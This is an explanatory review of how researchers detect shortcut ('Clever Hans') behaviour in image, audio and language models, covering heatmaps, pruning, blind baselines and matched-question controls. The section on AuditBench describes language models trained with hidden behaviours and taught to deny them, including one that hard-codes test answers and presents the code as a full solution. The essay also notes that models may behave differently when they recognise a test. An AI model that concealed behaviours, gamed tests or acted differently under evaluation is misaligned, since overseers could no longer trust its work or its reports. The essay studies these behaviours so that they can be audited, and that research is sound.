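|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues judge that nobody who was unaware of the shortcuts conclusively rejected a flawed model with any of the methods, and that among those who were told, only the TCAV users did. That is fair if the aim is to keep a flawed model out of hospitals, since a 3 is the middle of the scale. Still, among people who were not told, each method lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3. The normal model kept its 4 with SmoothGrad and TCAV, but the influential pictures made people warier of both models. Oddly, people who were told about shortcuts but saw no explanations preferred the flawed model, so a one-point difference between medians may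 not mean much.

The study tested neither LRP nor SpRAy, which matters most when the shortcut is unknown. The cause-for-concern measure uses only pictures without the cue, whereas SpRAy searches a whole dataset, which in the horse example included many pictures with the tag. The study's pessimistic result applies best to someone who has a finished model but not its training data.

### What heatmaps contain and what people can see

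Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise the cause-for-concern measure. They invented an ideal heatmap method that marked the shortcut's exact location and a useless one that produced random noise. The measure scored the ideal method 0.991 and the useless one 0.996, so it hardly distinguished the two.

They instead trained a second program to judge, from a single explanation, whether the model behind it was flawed. For each planted cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models, used 70 of each to train the judge, and tested it on the other 30 of each. On random heatmaps, the judge was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. On real heatmaps for pictures of simple coloured 3D shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time. It succeeded even with pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes, where a person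 could see nothing wrong.

This is only a partial rebuttal. Cardozo and colleagues show that heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut that people overlook. But their judge had studied explanations from 70 models with the same planted flaw, and an auditor looking for an unknown flaw would have no such examples to learn from.

Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider an auditor without the original data. Suppose a company has no tagged pictures and receives a horse classifier that relies on the tag. Every answer and every heatmap looks right, so the company approves the model. SpRAy cannot help, because there are no tagged pictures to group. The team trained a network on handwritten digits in which 70% of the 8s had a small mark in the corner. The network looked sound on unmarked digits but lost about 30%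 of its accuracy when every digit had the mark. The team assumed that the user would approve the model and did not test this with real people, but the argument does not depend on how careful the user is.

Their remedy is to weaken whatever the approved pictures do not use. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activity $a_i$ of each neuron by

$$c_i = \frac{E[a_i^2]}{E[a_i^2] + \lambda}$$

where $E[a_i^2]$ is the neuron's average squared activity on the approved pictures and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pruning. With $\lambda = 1$, a neuron whose average is 9 keeps 90% of its activity, while one that never responds to those pictures is switched off. A neuron that detects tags would be among the latter.

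Pruning nearly closed the gap between marked and unmarked digits. On skin lesions, a refined version raised accuracy on pictures with a coloured patch by more than ten percentage points but did not completely remove the shortcut. It did not help with a grey frame around pictures of mountain bikes. Pruning can also remove useful features that are missing from the approved pictures, and the user cannot measure the benefit without knowing the cue.

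### Flaws found in pretrained image models

The best evidence for explanation methods comes from finding flaws that nobody planted. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied models that learn general features from large picture collections without labels for any particular task. Other developers build on these models, so one shortcut can spread to many products. The group used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that shows which parts of two pictures make a model treat them as similar.

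PubMedCLIP, one of the models, was trained on medical images. The group used its features to build a classifier for COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which was 88.6% accurate when both classes were weighted equally. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar partly because both images had writing on them.

Comparing accuracy by data source also exposed a problem. The classifier was right about every X-ray from the US National Institutes of Health, none of which showed COVID-19. In the other collection, it diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who did not have it. This comparison is simpler than BiLRP, but it requires knowing where each X-ray came from, and it does not show that writing was the cue.

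The group also tested CLIP, a widely used model that learns by matching pictures to text, and found that it relied on a logo in the corner of some garbage truck pictures. A classifier built on CLIP got 85.0% of truck pictures right, but 80.5% when the group put the logo on every picture. Anders and colleagues had already found this logo, but the test shows that CLIP's features have the same weakness.

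A more surprising case was a simple program for spotting manufacturing defects. Heatmaps showed that it relied partly on fine-grained detail in the background. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a better way of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Someone upgrading a factory's software could have caused this unknowingly. The explanation led to a specific, correct prediction, but such successes do not show how many flaws the same methods miss, so planted flaws are still needed.

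### Audits of language models with hidden flaws

Since 2025, researchers have run similar tests on language models, in which investigators look for flaws that someone else has planted. These flaws are mostly unwanted habits and loyalties rather than shortcuts. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had been trained to exploit its reward system. People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead in *AuditBench*.

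Researchers trained 56 versions of a language model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained further not to admit it. An agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them described the behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts.

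The three most helpful tools were still ways of prompting the model:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Giving the model plain text to continue | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |

These figures are for versions in which a second AI model wrote many different prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than conversation. The agent did not use text continuation at all in two thirds of the attempts where it was available.

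Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse on average. One tool, which alters the model's activity to make it more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

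These results support the advice in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to try simple methods such as prompting first and to design new ones only when those fail. A stronger agent, however, might make better use of the internal tools. The scoring also does not penalize wrong guesses, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model.

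One of the hidden behaviours closely resembles a Clever Hans effect. When a programming problem is impossible, the model writes code that returns the answers the tests expect, and presents it as a full solution. A tool that breaks the model's activity into recognisable features found several related to competitive programming. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model's programs worked on anything except the tests.

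## Controls before crediting a model with an ability

The agent in *AuditBench* could have exposed the fake programs by running them on inputs that the tests left out, a check that needs no access to a model's internal activity. Bob Sturm, who studies software that analyses music, had been calling for such controls since 2014, when he ran experiments on three music systems, modelled on the tests of Hans, in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*. He used "horse" for a system that appears capable of a remarkable human feat but works by using irrelevant characteristics of its input. *On horses in MIR* (2014) explains that the word is not an insult, because a horse may still be good enough for a particular use.

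In *The "Horse" Inside* (2016), Sturm examined a neural network that sorted ballroom recordings into seven dances and got 190 of 206 right. The task was meant to test rhythm recognition, but each dance in the collection also had a typical tempo. Sturm sped up or slowed down each correctly classified recording in small steps, keeping the pitch the same, until the network's answer changed. Tempo changes of at most 6% reduced its accuracy to chance, while pitch shifts of up to 16% had little effect.

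This was a worst case, since Sturm kept adjusting each recording until the network failed. When he stretched all the recordings by various amounts up to 15%, the network still recognised about two thirds of the waltzes. But he could also make it give a wrong answer he had chosen, as Pfungst had with Hans. At about 130 beats per minute, the network labelled every cha-cha and every jive a tango.

### Withholding what the task needs

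If a model can do well without information that the task requires, a high score on the full task is poor evidence that it has the ability. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the second sentence. It got about 67% right on one large dataset and 53% on another, compared with about a third for guessing on either.

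The clues came from the crowd workers who wrote the second sentences. For example, someone who has to contradict a sentence quickly will often just add "not" or "nobody". Having language models write the sentences does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in model-written sentences, and the clues were more alike between models than between models and people.

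The same control works for questions about pictures. Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan (2019), in *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, described "blind" models that did fairly well without looking at the images. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reported that models often kept a high accuracy on medical questions after the images had gone. In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, in *Mirage*, tested four leading models on six sets of questions about images or videos, with and without the visuals. They summarised the results as a "mirage score":

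$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

The models' average mirage scores were between 70% and 80%. This measure exaggerates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that gets 50% without images and 75% with them has a mirage score of 67%, even if the wording gave it no help. The accuracies themselves are more informative. Guessing would get 20% to 25% on the three tests below, which have four or five options per question.

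| Test | GPT-5.1, no images | GPT-5.1, images | Gemini 3 Pro, no images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 44% | 62% | 32% | 69% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 44% | 66% | 38% | 78% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 48% | 76% | 45% | 81% |

Both models clearly got some of their accuracy from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model on every test, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding images. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two tests. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 38% without images and 40 percentage points more with them.

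How researchers withhold the image can also affect a model's score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on all three tests than when they asked the question as if the image were there. Checks that ask a model to guess may therefore miss some of the clues in a test.

Another control is to train a model on only the suspected cue. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on that test therefore cannot show that a model reads the X-rays, though this result does not mean that the image models ignored them.

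In *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, Raimondi, Passemiers and colleagues (2021) compared programs that predict which mutations drive cancer with a baseline that used only whether a mutation was in a gene known to contain such mutations. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the baseline scored 98.1 and the best program scored 94.3. On a new dataset in which every gene contained both harmful and harmless mutations, the baseline fell to 50.0 and the same program fell to 72.3. That program had probably relied partly on the gene, but it could also distinguish some harmful mutations from harmless ones in the same gene.

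Some tests of image models pass this control. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA got 94% of 300 yes-or-no questions right with the images. Without them, it answered "no" every time and got 50%.

Withholding the image shows what a model can do without it. A model may still use the image when it has one, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the answer alone does not show whether the model used the image.

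Developers can also train models to decline a question when its image is missing or wrong. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues did this in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026), using questions paired with the right image, a blank one or a wrong one. Before training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45% to 88% of the questions with a blank or wrong image, and afterwards to 3% to 18%. However, the trained models sometimes declined when the image was right. One model did so between 3.5% and 25% of the time, depending on the training run.

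### Changing one thing at a time

Some cues run through the whole input, so researchers cannot simply remove them. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied scanners that send laser pulses into tissue and record the resulting sound. A network could tell without error which of two scanners of the same make and model had produced an image, even after the researchers had corrected the visible differences. It was almost as accurate when given only a 3 by 3 millimetre patch, about 1% of the image.

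A diagnostic model could therefore use the scanner as a shortcut. To test whether one would, the group trained models to detect peripheral artery disease and varied how strongly illness was linked to the scanner in the training data. One model learned from data with a moderate link, about as strong as if three quarters of the people on one scanner were ill and three quarters of those on the other were healthy. It did well when the test data had the same link, and much worse when the link weakened or reversed. A model trained without the link did about equally well whatever the link in the test data. When the link was perfect, models classified everyone on one scanner as ill and everyone on the other as healthy. Hospitals could easily create such a link by accident, for example if a specialist clinic used one scanner and a screening programme used the other.

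The dispute over theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe, depends on the same kind of control. In a standard test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what that person thinks is inside. A model could pass by tracking the person's belief or by recognising a famous puzzle. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski tested models on 40 new tasks. Each came with matched versions in which the person's belief was true, and a model had to get every version right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved about as many tasks as six-year-olds do.

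Tomer Ullman had made small changes to the test that should reverse the answer, such as making the bag transparent so that the person can see the popcorn. According to Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 often passed the original test but failed Ullman's version. Natalie Shapira and colleagues concluded in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) that models had some of the ability but that it was not robust. These results are compatible with Kosinski's, partly because GPT-4 is newer than GPT-3.5. But his matched versions do not rule out failures on changes he did not try.

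Researchers have since applied this approach to newer models, on everyday decisions rather than beliefs. In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive? Many models said to walk, forgetting that the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that "drive" is not proof of reasoning either, because a model might recommend driving whatever the errand. They wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement, such as replacing a couch that someone has to move with a lamp. Their score is

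$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where $p_A$ is how often the model chooses the more demanding option when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ is how often it chooses that option after the edit. A model that always plays safe scores 0.

| | Requirement applies ($p_A$) | Requirement removed ($p_R$) | Score ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
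| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first among the ten models tested on the first column alone, but fourth on the paired score. The human figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. Several of these models now have newer versions, but the scoring problem applies equally to them.

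An irrelevant change can also affect a model without making its answer wrong. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for the kinetic energy of an object and mentioned the floor area of the laboratory. The model gave the right answer whatever the area was, but when the area rose from 10 to 80 square metres, the probability it gave to that answer fell to about a third of its original value.

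### Checking the route as well as the answer

Researchers can also check how a model reaches its answer. In ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Claas Beger and colleagues, in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), asked models to state the rule as well. With text grids, some models matched human accuracy, but their rules captured the intended idea much less often than people's did. With image grids, accuracy fell sharply, yet the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate the models on text and underestimate them on images.

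A stated rule may not be the rule the model used, however. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested without images often described a picture in detail and reasoned from it. In September 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, proposed a check that does not take the written reasoning at its word. They stop the model after each step, make it answer, and measure how spread out its probabilities are:

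$$H_t = -\sum_a p_t(a)\log p_t(a)$$

Here $p_t(a)$ is the probability of continuing with $a$ when the model has to answer after step $t$. $H_t$ is about 0.69 when two continuations each have probability 0.5, and 0 when one has probability 1. A low value near the start suggests that the answer was already fixed and that the later steps only justify it.

To test the method, the team gave small models shortcuts. They added a hint to some prompts that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number. They also trained a model on maths problems in which the question number was always the answer. They counted a response as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. The method then had to rank one shortcut response against one honest response, where chance is 50%. It ranked the pair correctly 87% of the time for the question numbers and 78% for the professor's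 hint, but only 64% for code problems with the professor's hint.

Early certainty can also come from knowing the answer, as when a person recalls that 7 × 8 is 56. The team used only difficult maths problems, which reduces the risk of mistaking knowledge for a shortcut, but a stronger model might find the same problems easy. The method seems best suited to choosing which answers to test again without the hint.

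### Questions nobody can answer yet

When Pfungst tested the horse with whispered sums, nobody in the tent knew the total. An unsolved mathematical problem is a stricter version of this control, because nobody anywhere knows the solution. If an AI system writes a proof, researchers can test it with Lean, a program that checks every step.

A model could guess whether a conjecture is true and be right half the time, but it could not guess a long proof. Persuasive writing also cannot influence Lean the way it might influence a human marker. The model could still have drawn on published work, as mathematicians do, so it matters how far the proof's main ideas go beyond that work. A valid proof built on new ideas would be strong evidence that the model can solve at least some research problems that experts could not.

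If an AI system proved a conjecture, we would know that it could do so, but much less about how. It might have had something like a mathematician's insight, or have tried and discarded a huge number of ideas. We also could not tell from one success how often it fails. None of this matters for the conjecture itself, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. It matters more for a diagnosis, because a model that relies on which scanner took the image may be wrong about patients at another hospital.

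### Does a shortcut rule out understanding?

Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded from their classifier's reliance on the copyright tag that it did not truly understand what a horse is. Such a conclusion is strongest when performance falls to chance without the cue, as it did with Hans's sums, because no success then remains for an ability to explain. One could also argue that understanding a thing includes knowing what makes a difference to it. On that view, a program that mistakes a cha-cha for a tango because the music is slightly faster does not know what a cha-cha is, even if it labels most recordings correctly.

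Finding that a model used a shortcut often shows only that its score was poor evidence of the ability, since the model may have the ability as well. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images. With the images, the models got 67% to 73% of the remaining 428 MMMU-Pro questions right, so they were clearly using them. They got only 15% to 23% of the remaining MicroVQA questions right. They may still have made some use of the images there, even though the scores look like guessing, because a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier wrong answers would score close to zero.

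People use shortcuts too. A student who rules out silly options in an exam may still know the subject. In the study by Li and colleagues, raters chose the more demanding option about 10% of the time when it wasn't needed. Whether someone can manage without the shortcut when it stops working seems more important, and researchers can test that in both people and models.

A badly designed test can also hide an ability. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone borrows a distinction from the study of language and the mind between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. For example, a person who misreads a sentence in bad light can still read. Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should allow for such limits in both.

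The transparent bag may be an example. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2025 study by Pi and colleagues, who found that models made many of their errors on Ullman's versions because they didn't work out that someone can see into a transparent bag. When the researchers spelled this out, many of the errors disappeared, which suggests that the models could represent beliefs but lacked some knowledge about bags. But once the question says that the person can see the popcorn, the model has much less to infer, and the researcher may be giving it a cue. A fair test would also give the same help in stories where it points to a different answer.

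Keller and Eisenmann also reject the argument that models can only be memorising because they are trained to predict text. They think a simple training goal does not settle what a model learns in order to meet it. That seems right, but it only leaves open the possibility of understanding. Tests are still needed to establish whether a particular model has a particular ability.

Those tests can mislead if the model recognises them. Asadi and colleagues found that models working without images were considerably more accurate when the dataset was named, probably because they had learned its patterns during training. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, so its results may not carry over to ordinary use. New, unpublished questions help against memorised answers, but the model may still recognise from their style that they are a test.
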